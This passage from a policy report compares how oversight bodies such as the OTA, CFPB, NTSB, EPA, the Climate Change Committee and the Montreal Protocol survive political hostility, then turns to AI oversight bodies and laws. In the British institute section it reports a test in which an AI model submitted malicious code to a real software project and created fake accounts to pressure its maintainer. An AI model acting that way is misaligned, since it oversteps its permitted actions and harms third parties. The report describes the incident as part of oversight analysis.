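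*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tested Lewis's idea on 63 organizations that the US government set up between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Independent organizations and those run by boards were at greater risk for roughly their first six years, and safer after that. An official expiry date made no clear difference to how long organizations lasted. Surprisingly, 83% of the closures happened while Democrats, who had created these organizations, held both the presidency and Congress. The exact timing is uncertain because there were only 47 closures to study, but the results give good reason to doubt that any one design works at every age. Boin and colleagues concluded that there was "no silver bullet" and that an organization's ability to adapt might matter more.

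*The Politics of Agency Death* (James et al., 2015) found that British ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, and that heavy media attention made this more likely. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on government budgets had some protection. A new minister looking for something to change might therefore be more likely to close a famous AI institute than an obscure one.

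### Six bodies compared

The averages don't show how a particular agency survived or closed. The bodies below differ in where their money comes from, who controls the top job, and who would complain if they disappeared.

| Body | Main source of money | Who controls the top job | Who would miss it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | A yearly vote in Congress | A board of 12 members of Congress | Congressional committees | Closed in 1995 |
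| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve, at the director's request | The president | Borrowers and consumer groups | Open but much weaker |
| US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews | Company fees and a yearly vote in Congress | The president | Drug companies, doctors and patients | Fees renewed six times |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Parliament's budget | Parliament | Few organized groups | Abolished in 2010 |
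| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | The state budget | Parliament | Environmental groups | Merged into another office in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | The Welsh government | Welsh ministers | Campaigners and some public bodies | Running since 2016 |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice on subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. The office had nearly every protection that Lewis measured. A law established it, the White House did not review its budget, and its director had a six-year term. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But these features protected it from the president, and its opponents were in Congress.

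Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and cutting Congress's own support staff was an easy place to start. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects they thought were outside its original purpose, such as health care. The House at one point voted for a Republican member's proposal to keep the office's work going, but the final 1996 budget paid only for closing it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still legally exists.

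*Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares the OTA with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived a similar attack. Shockley attributes the endowment's survival to a lively network of organizations around it that could generate political support. The endowment gave grants to museums, theaters and orchestras across the country, whose supporters could call their representatives. The OTA's studies may have saved taxpayers far more than they cost, but they went to congressional committees, and no town lost a local institution such as a theater when they stopped.

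Some of the work eventually returned. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger team for it in 2019. Legislators can't easily close the GAO to get rid of one team, because they depend on it for many other duties. That is an argument for putting an AI overseer inside a larger organization, but the parent organization can quietly move the team's money and staff to something else.

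### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices banks, lenders and debt collectors on behalf of consumers. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and exempted its funding from the yearly budget vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that the director instead requests money from the Federal Reserve every quarter, up to an annual limit that rises with labor costs.

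For years this worked as its designers had hoped. The agency survived roughly 100 attempts by legislators to change its structure and funding, according to American Banker's *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*. It also survived two Supreme Court cases. In the 2024 case, payday lenders argued that its funding violated the Constitution's requirement that Congress appropriate public money by law. The Court rejected this argument seven to two, holding that a law is enough if it identifies the money's source and purpose.

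The earlier ruling, in 2020, did more damage. Congress had allowed a president to remove the director only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty, and the Court struck down that protection. In February 2025, President Trump fired the director and soon made Russell Vought acting director. Vought also headed the White House budget office, which Congress had deliberately kept from controlling the agency.

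Vought told the Federal Reserve that the CFPB needed no money for the next quarter, and the administration tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff. By mid-August, the agency had also dropped 16 of the roughly 35 enforcement cases that were active when Trump took office, and it cannot bring those cases again, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*.

In July 2025, Congress lowered the funding limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labor costs. Senate Republicans had first proposed a limit of zero, but the rules for budget bills that can pass with a simple majority did not allow it.

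The administration then argued that the CFPB couldn't legally draw any money, because the law funds it from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022. Mayer Brown's *Regulatory Rollback and Lingering Limbo* (2026) describes this argument and the staff union's reply that "earnings" means all incoming money, not just profit. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that three judges had ruled against the attempt by late September 2026. The policy that had almost closed the agency was suspended by then, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

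The courts have also given the staff some protection. In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let the administration immediately cut about two-thirds of them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). But the agency had already announced that all staff would have to move to its Washington headquarters, which was likely to cause many to resign, and Trump had nominated a strong critic of the agency to lead it.

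The guaranteed income probably prevented a quick closure. Congress couldn't end the agency by leaving it out of a yearly budget, and judges had a specific law to enforce when the agency's own leaders tried to cut off the money. But the income could not make those leaders investigate anyone. *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein, 2026) pointed out that the agency's leaders could limit it to the bare legal minimum whether its budget was large or small.

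It also isn't clear that the lower funding limit constrained the agency. In their revised layoff plan, CFPB leaders cited the new limit of $466.8 million and noted that the previous budget included $526.4 million for pay alone. Yet in December 2025 Vought estimated that the agency needed only $279.6 million to carry out its legal duties through September 2026 (Dodd Frank Update, 2025), so the planned cuts were partly a choice to do less.

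The design even made that choice easier. The Congressional Research Service links the large swings in the agency's budget to the director's nearly complete control over it. Requests peaked at $729 million in fiscal 2024 and fell to $494 million the next year. By not controlling the budget itself, Congress gave more power to the director and, after 2020, to the president.

### Drug companies pay for drug reviews

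Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies to review their new drugs. Reviews had been slow because the agency lacked staff, and companies were losing sales while they waited. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA committed to deadlines. A full application now costs a company more than $4 million, and fees cover well over half of the agency's spending on drug reviews.

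The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it each time, most recently in 2022, and the current term ends in September 2027. Expiry dates are usually dangerous for oversight, but the industry has a strong reason to want this authority renewed, because without the fees the FDA would lose reviewers and new drugs would reach the market later. The law also discourages Congress from replacing public money with the fees, because the FDA can collect them only if its ordinary funding stays above a minimum that rises with inflation.

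In return, companies get to negotiate with the FDA before each renewal over the fees and what they will pay for. The agency also has to consult patients and consumer groups, but these groups don't take part in the main negotiations. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on approving drugs but not on watching for harm after people started taking them. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and relaxed it further in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks.

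Researchers disagree about how the deadlines affected safety. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. The same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Both findings could be right, because rushed decisions may have harmed some patients while earlier access helped many more.

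Fees did not protect the FDA from cuts by its own government either. In March 2025, the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's employees. It said drug reviewers would keep their jobs, so the fees may have protected the work companies pay for more than the agency's other work.

AI developers have less reason than drug companies to support a fee. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a slow reviewer costs it money. A badly staffed testing institute doesn't delay an AI developer that can release a model without anyone's approval. An AI fee would therefore probably have to be compulsory. It would also come from very few companies. If five developers each paid $20 million toward a $100 million institute and one moved abroad or won an exemption, the institute would lose a fifth of its income. A law could prevent this by fixing the total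 and dividing it among the remaining companies, which would then pay $25 million each. The companies should have no say over which tests the money pays for, because a payer's priorities can easily become the regulator's, as the drug fees show.

### Offices for future generations

People who haven't been born can't vote or hire a lobbyist, so they are the most extreme case of a diffuse interest. Several countries have appointed officials to speak for them.

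Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from the government and comment on bills in many fields. He could also ask for time to prepare his comments, which gave him some power to delay a vote. Members of the Knesset came to think the commission cost too much and interfered with their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they didn't replace him, and in 2010 they abolished the position.

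Hungary's parliament created a similar post in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to fill it the following year. Fülöp investigated complaints from the public and could take part in court cases. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution. From 2012, the new constitution merged Hungary's four specialized commissioners into one general office. The representative of future generations became a deputy there, with fewer staff and much less power to act alone.

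Both officials could obstruct the politicians who controlled their jobs and budgets, and neither had a large group of voters to defend them. The Israeli commission closed because legislators objected to it, but the Hungarian merger was part of a much wider weakening of checks on the government, which even a popular commissioner might not have survived.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law passed the year before. The commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long term and make recommendations that those bodies must answer publicly. But the commissioner can't block a law or a project, so ministers have less to gain from abolishing the post. The law also gives public bodies their own duty to consider future generations, so part of the system would remain if the post disappeared. Still, the party that created the post led every Welsh government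 for the post's first ten years, so its survival is weak evidence that it could withstand a hostile government.

An overseer with little power can still be shut down, as the OTA was, even though it couldn't block anything. But an official who can block decisions needs protection from the people who make them, and Israel's commissioner had very little.

### Harder to starve, harder to correct

Insulating an overseer from politicians also makes it harder for voters to correct its mistakes. In the 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways so that transportation would not become a "political football". As president a decade later, he complained that transportation policy was incoherent because so many separate agencies controlled parts of it. Lewis uses this story to show the drawback of insulation. Presidents answer to the whole country,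 and every agency they can't direct makes it harder for them to do what they were elected to do.

The CFPB's critics make a similar argument. They consider the agency a politicized burden on business, and a voter who agreed with them in 2024 could reasonably ask why judges were keeping it open in 2026. The best answer is that Congress created the agency by law and can abolish it the same way, so the voter's complaint should go to Congress. That answer is less satisfying when the agency is doing harm, because laws are so hard to pass that a bad agency could last for decades.

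Hearings and audits can provide some accountability without threatening an agency's budget. The CFPB's director has to answer questions in Congress twice a year, and the GAO audits the agency annually. But both depend on the agency's cooperation. When the GAO examined the CFPB's reorganization in 2025, the CFPB declined to meet the auditors or provide the information they wanted, citing the lawsuits.

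A compromise would be to protect some functions more than others. An institute that tests AI models and publishes the results can embarrass a company but can't stop a release. Other experts can criticize its mistakes, so it could safely have five years of guaranteed funding and a leader whom ministers can't easily dismiss. An authority that can keep a model off the market could do much more harm by being wrong, so elected officials should be able to overrule it openly. The US government's AI testing center does only the first kind of work, yet it began with almost none of these protections because the executive branch set it up without a law establishing it.

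## Which rules make someone look when the public does not?

Some laws have kept officials examining a danger for decades while most voters ignored it. These laws usually tie the examination to something that will happen anyway, such as a crash or the arrival of a set date. Getting anyone to act on the findings is much harder. The ozone treaty and paid consumer advocates have the best records of changing what companies do without much public attention, though both had advantages that AI oversight may lack.

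### Police patrols and fire alarms

Many political scientists once complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that these critics were looking for only one kind of oversight, which the paper calls police patrols. On a patrol, legislators check some of an agency's decisions for problems, for instance by holding hearings, even if no one has complained.

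The other kind, the fire alarm, leaves the checking to people outside Congress. Legislators give citizens and interest groups the right to see what an agency is doing, object to it, and take their complaint to a court or to Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer this, because a patrol takes up time on decisions that bother nobody, while a legislator who answers an alarm can take credit for helping the person who raised it.

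Selin (2023) reports in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that an alarm doesn't always work by itself, and that a legislator occasionally has to step in.

The distinction also applies to an agency that watches companies. A health department can inspect restaurants or wait for customers to report food poisoning. Waiting works only if customers notice they are ill and can guess which meal caused it.

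People harmed by AI often can't tell that AI was the cause, so they don't know to complain about it. A job applicant screened out by a faulty model gets the same rejection letter as other rejected applicants. The victim of a cyberattack probably won't know whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone whether a better safety test would have stopped it. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to complain, even though the developer put everyone at risk. But developers notice immediately when a test is expensive or pointless. A legislature that relied on complaints would therefore hear far more about excessive oversight than about inadequate oversight.

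### Investigating every crash

Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railroads, roads, pipelines and ships, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board investigates without waiting for a complaint, then publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes.

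The National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to make the changes it recommends. But the Transportation Department must reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The board then judges whether the response is acceptable. Its yearly report to Congress must cover the response to each recommendation, according to the legal text in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1117*. PolicyRisk's *Title 49 Transportation*, a summary of the law, adds that the report must list recommendations the board closed as unacceptable, with an explanation from each side.

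The board's lack of regulatory power is an advantage in investigations, because the board has no earlier approval of its own to defend. If the FAA had investigated the 737 MAX crashes, it would have been examining an aircraft it had certified itself. The board does depend on manufacturers' engineers for help, since they know the aircraft best.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. According to its *Safety Recommendations* page, it closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025, a success rate of 88%. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, put the rate at almost 82% for the board's history up to then. The record with the FAA looks somewhat worse. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the agency and found that the board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after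 another crash.

These percentages count a minor change to a maintenance manual the same as a major change to the whole industry. Expensive recommendations can take decades to be adopted. The board began calling for systems that stop trains automatically after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. It kept recommending them for almost forty years, but Congress acted only after a 2008 collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people and made the news. Congress required the systems within weeks, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

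Even a disaster may not be enough to get safety fixes enacted. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 50 recommendations. All of them must be carried out to prevent another such accident, according to the *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026). One would require equipment that, in simulations, could have warned the pilots 59 seconds ahead, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. The Senate and the House each passed a safety bill, but Congress had not reconciled the two by late July 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

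An AI accident board would have a harder job than an aviation one. A plane crash is nearly impossible to hide, and it leaves behind wreckage and flight recorders. An AI failure may leave evidence only in the developer's own records, so the board would depend on laws that require developers to report incidents and keep those records.

### Deadlines that anyone can enforce

The Clean Air Act uses dates instead of accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants in outdoor air, and the law requires it to review each limit at least every five years. If the agency misses the deadline, anyone can take it to court. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) describes how such a case proceeds:

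1. The person or group notifies the EPA and waits 60 days.
2. They sue. The agency seldom has a defense, because the date has plainly passed, so the two sides mostly argue about a new one.
3. They agree on a schedule, or a judge sets one. If the agency breaks a court-ordered schedule, the judge can hold it in contempt.
4. The EPA carries out the review and still decides what the rule will contain.

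A judge can also make the agency pay the other side's legal costs, which helps small groups afford to sue.

A five-year review deadline gets around the problem of invisible harm because any lawyer can tell when it has passed, even though a person with asthma can't tell whether a stricter ozone limit would have prevented last night's attack. Missing a review deadline also does less damage than missing the renewal date in a sunset clause, because the old limit stays in force.

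The deadlines achieved little by themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 of them and found that the EPA had missed 84%, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a think tank critical of the EPA, but Congress's own auditor, the GAO, found similar delays. Its *Clean Air Act* (2005) reported that the agency had finished 256 of 338 tasks late, 94 of them by more than two years. For toxic air pollutants, the EPA had met on time only 12 of the 303 requirements then due, according to figures in Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006).

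Lawsuits made a large difference to whether the EPA reviewed its pollution rules. Until 2003 the agency didn't regularly review its limits on the six common pollutants. Four lawsuits to enforce review deadlines followed, and by April 2012 it had reviewed all six. The EPA must also review its separate standards for toxic pollutants every eight years. GAO found that by October 2014 the agency had completed 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after deadline suits, and another 57 were overdue. The agency might have done some of the 27 without being sued, but the backlog suggests it would not have done many.

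Critics think this gives the groups that sue too much influence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says settlements let activists set agency policy. EPA officials told GAO that the suits changed only the timing and order of rules. The US Chamber of Commerce disputed that conclusion in *Examining the Federal Regulatory System to Improve Accountability, Transparency and Integrity* (Kovacs, 2015). The settlements GAO examined did not dictate the content of any rule, but the power to decide which review comes first still matters when dozens are overdue.

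A more serious weakness has appeared under the second Trump administration. By April 2026, the EPA was late in reviewing its limits on five of the six pollutants, and nobody had a suit pending to force those reviews. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) explains that environmental groups had not sued because they expected to dislike the results. More than a dozen groups did sue that month over the sixth pollutant, fine particles, because the EPA had not named the areas with too much of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Fails to Identify Areas With Dangerous Pollution, Suit Says* (2026). The previous administration had set a stricter limit on fine particles in 2024, and the EPA was asking another court to strike it down.

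A deadline suit works best when the agency is slow but broadly willing. If its leaders want weaker rules, forcing a review may give them the chance to write some.

The Clean Air Act did a lot of good despite the delays. Emissions of the six pollutants fell by 54% between 1970 and 2004 while the economy nearly tripled, according to EPA figures in GAO's 2005 report. Soot limits that arrive four years late are still useful, but a test for dangerous AI models would probably be worthless after the same delay, so an AI law would need shorter deadlines and faster courts.

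This kind of enforcement would also need someone with the right to sue. US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. Someone who lives in a smoggy city can usually do that, but someone who faces a slightly greater risk of an AI catastrophe might not be able to. Some state courts are less strict, so such enforcement would be easier to write into a state AI law than a national one.

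### A government that has to reply

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legally binding target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050. Governments must also set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead. The Act created the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts who advise on the limits and report to Parliament every year on progress. The part of the Act titled *The Committee on Climate Change* requires the government to answer the points in each report by October 15.

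Ministers can reject every recommendation. David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, wanted the committee to set the targets itself, but the Labour government kept that power for ministers, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025).

Governments have gone on replying. The list in UK Government's *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), which officials have kept up to date, includes a reply to every report from 2020 to 2025. But the October date has become rather notional, because a minister can extend it by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects:

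| Report | What happened to the October 15 deadline |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The government published its response to the recommendations in March 2023 |
| 2023 | Ministers moved the deadline to October 31 |
| 2024 | Ministers moved the deadline to December 19 |
| 2025 | Ministers extended the deadline again and replied on October 29 |

The 2024 date comes from NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024). A two-month delay hardly matters for a 2050 target, but it would matter more if the experts had warned about an AI model already on sale.

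Britain's emissions in 2025 were 50% lower than in 1990, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. But the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target, and no plans for 17%. It is hard to say how much of this progress the Act caused. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where carbon prices and cheaper wind power helped push out coal. A recession and a pandemic also made the early budgets easier to meet.

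The Act has had some force beyond the committee's advice. Campaigners challenged the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets, and the High Court found the plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. According to a University of Oxford article, the Act's framework stayed the same over seven governments while the policies kept changing.

That agreement has now ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, though only five of her party's MPs had voted against it in 2008. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading the polls, promised to drop the target of cutting net emissions to zero. In September 2026 the MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus on climate "has broken down", partly because of high gas prices and the cost of living. The Act still works for now.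 In 2026 Parliament approved the next carbon budget, which requires emissions to be cut by about 87%, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

The Act worked well in the quiet years and ran into trouble when energy bills drew public attention, which is nearly the reverse of the worry about AI oversight. A duty to reply is a small burden on a government while few people care about the subject. Once voters are angry about the costs, a parliamentary majority can abolish the duty along with the targets.

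### Tightening a treaty without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody can feel the ozone layer thinning, and the skin cancers that result may appear decades later, so victims could not have raised the alarm in time.

The treaty instead requires its members to reassess the limits at least every four years. Before each reassessment, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The members also meet every year. They can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit binds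 every member about six months later, and national parliaments don't need to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members have used this procedure repeatedly. In 1987, industrialized countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries to 1996. In 2007, long after most people had stopped worrying about the ozone layer, they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, early substitutes that do less damage. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

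Routine measurement has also exposed cheating that no victim could have noticed. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples from remote monitoring stations showed emissions of one CFC rising since about 2012, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide from 2010. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after the discovery became public. This was a clear example of police-patrol oversight, though it took several years to find the violation.

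Commercial interests also helped. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had opposed restrictions for years, but it supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw a business opportunity. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs, and a treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. That can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont didn't have substitutes ready for most uses in 1987, and the scientific evidence against CFCs became much stronger in 1988. But once companies had invested in substitutes, they had good reason to want the limits enforced.

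An AI law could copy the adjustment procedure fairly easily. A legislature could let a specialist body change which models the law covers as computing gets cheaper, which would prevent some of the drift described earlier. An AI equivalent of DuPont would be harder to find. A developer might gain from strict limits if it could prove its models were safer, but nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is the way chemists could measure how much a substitute damaged ozone.

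### Paying someone to speak for the public

Most electricity companies in the United States have had a local monopoly, so state commissions decide what they may charge. Their hearings are long and technical. The company sends lawyers and economists, but households face Olson's problem and seldom send anyone. In response, many states set up an office to represent household customers, mostly from the 1970s onward.

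The office can typically take part in any case before the commission, demand company records, call its own experts and appeal the decision. Customers usually pay for it through a small charge passed on in their bills. Suppose an office costs $4 million a year in a state with two million households, or $2 each. If it lowers a typical yearly bill of $1,800 by just 1%, each household saves $18, which is nine times its share of the office's cost but too little to justify hiring its own lawyer.

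Consumer advocate offices do seem to make a difference. In a 2014 study of American electricity regulation, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that commissions treated households more favorably where an advocate represented them. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving Florida's advocate accounted for about three-quarters of the electricity rate reductions there between 1976 and 2002, worth billions of dollars. Neither finding is conclusive, because states that set up an advocate may already have been friendlier to consumers, and the Florida commission might have ordered some of the reductions without a settlement.

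An advocate also needs a clear idea of what its clients want. Households want lower bills, and anyone can check whether they got them. But an office that focuses on bills may oppose spending that prevents fires or blackouts. An AI advocate with a general duty to represent consumers might likewise argue for cheaper and faster chatbots. A legislature that cared about severe accidents would have to make preventing them the office's job.

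The advocate also needs a formal proceeding to attend. A law could give an AI advocate a seat in the kind of quiet technical group that Culpepper studied, such as one that decides what auditors check, and access to the same documents the companies have. The advocate's office would still depend on politicians for its budget and leader, so it would need some of the same protection as the overseer.

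### Which designs could do without the public?

Consumer advocates come closest to working without public attention, because their staff get paid to turn up whether or not anyone is following the case. Governments also kept tightening the ozone treaty after the public lost interest, but companies selling substitutes helped, and few governments wanted to deny the problem.

Deadline suits depend on the attention of a few organizations instead of millions of people. Those organizations need donors, and events in 2026 have shown that they also need some hope of a good result. Meeting those needs is much easier than keeping an entire country interested. OSHA's press releases worked in a similar way, by reaching unions and local employers.

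The NTSB and the Climate Change Committee reliably examine problems, and officials reliably answer them. On expensive changes, both bodies mostly help by making better use of public attention when it comes. That can be very useful, because legislators in a hurry tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available, as Romano complained about financial laws. If an AI accident frightened the public next year, a body that had investigated smaller failures while the public paid little attention could at least offer legislators a proposal based on evidence.

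## Are the first AI oversight bodies and laws holding?

As of December 2026, the state laws aimed at developers of the most advanced AI still stand, and the newer ones add duties the first one lacked. The US government's testing center is doing much worse. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Colorado rewrote a broader AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed one part of its AI Act while it began enforcing another. Several of these setbacks came when the public was very worried about AI, so fading attention can't be their only cause.

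### The American testing center

The Commerce Department launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. No law established it, and AI companies cooperated voluntarily. The Trump administration kept the institute but has renamed it twice, first in 2025 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

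The center had a turbulent 2026:

| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Officials hired a director and fired him within days. The commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the center |
| June | A House committee voted unanimously to put the center into law |
| August | Members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports |
| October | The administration reportedly planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House |
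| November | It still had no permanent leader, because the second director had resigned after a few months |

Much of this record comes from an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story also cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

Vacant posts and unpublished reports are two of the six routes to weaker oversight described earlier. The vacancy probably does less damage than an empty board would, because the head of the center's parent institute is acting director and can make decisions. The missing reports are harder to assess. The center may have found dangers that would be unwise to describe in public, nobody may have had the authority to approve a report, or officials may have wanted to spare AI companies embarrassment. The White House didn't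 answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

The center is still working. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tried it on about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. A public testing body should produce results like this, but a private partner published this one and is free to choose what it releases.

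The center's funding is another weakness. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The House committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't yet know how much the center needed. At 3% inflation, a flat $20 million would lose about 14% of its value by the last year. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

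It isn't clear whether moving closer to the White House will hurt the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center helps test new models before companies release them, so its warnings are more useful if they quickly reach someone who can act on them. Some people told the Associated Press that the center might gain prominence and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could be right, since a center that depends on the president's interest will have influence only while that interest lasts. If the center were still publishing, outsiders could at least compare its findings with what the White House says about them.

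### The British institute

The British equivalent also began without its own law. In early 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that this reversed an earlier promise to study bias and misinformation, though he says the name change may have been mostly cosmetic.

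The institute lost part of its remit, but it kept its main job and a much larger budget than the American center. It also still publishes its results, even embarrassing ones. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, described one of the institute's own tests going wrong. An Anthropic model being tested with internet access had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

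The comparison suggests that an overseer can do reasonably well for a few years without a law behind it. British ministers have often closed bodies that their predecessors created, so the institute's survival after the 2024 change of government is also some evidence of this. But Britain may have found it easier to support such a body because most of the companies it tests are American. Labour had promised to give the institute a legal basis, but Kraus reported in August 2025 that the government was still delaying AI legislation. Ministers can therefore shrink or close the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

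### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024. It dealt with discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. It had little to do with the dangerous abilities of advanced models. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked legislators to simplify it. They failed twice to agree on how, and instead delayed its start from February to June 2026.

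Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a working group Polis set up in October 2025 released a new proposal in mid-March 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the old law, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Three days later, a judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state's attorney general to pause enforcement. Legislators then adopted the working group's proposal almost word for word, and Polis signed it on May 14.

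Colorado's new AI law takes effect in January 2027. The old one would have required a company that used AI to screen job applicants to run a risk management program, assess the system's effects, and take care to avoid discrimination. Under the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the company must instead tell applicants that it uses the system and, within 30 days, explain the system's role to those it rejects. Applicants can correct wrong information about themselves and ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

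Colorado replaced what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight with "fire alarm" oversight. The new notices partly solve a problem with using this kind of oversight for AI, because rejected applicants will now learn that software was involved. But one applicant can't tell whether the software rejects women or older people more often than others. The old law would have required the company to check for that pattern. Applicants also can't sue under the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action.

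Whether the change was a correction or a loss is disputed:

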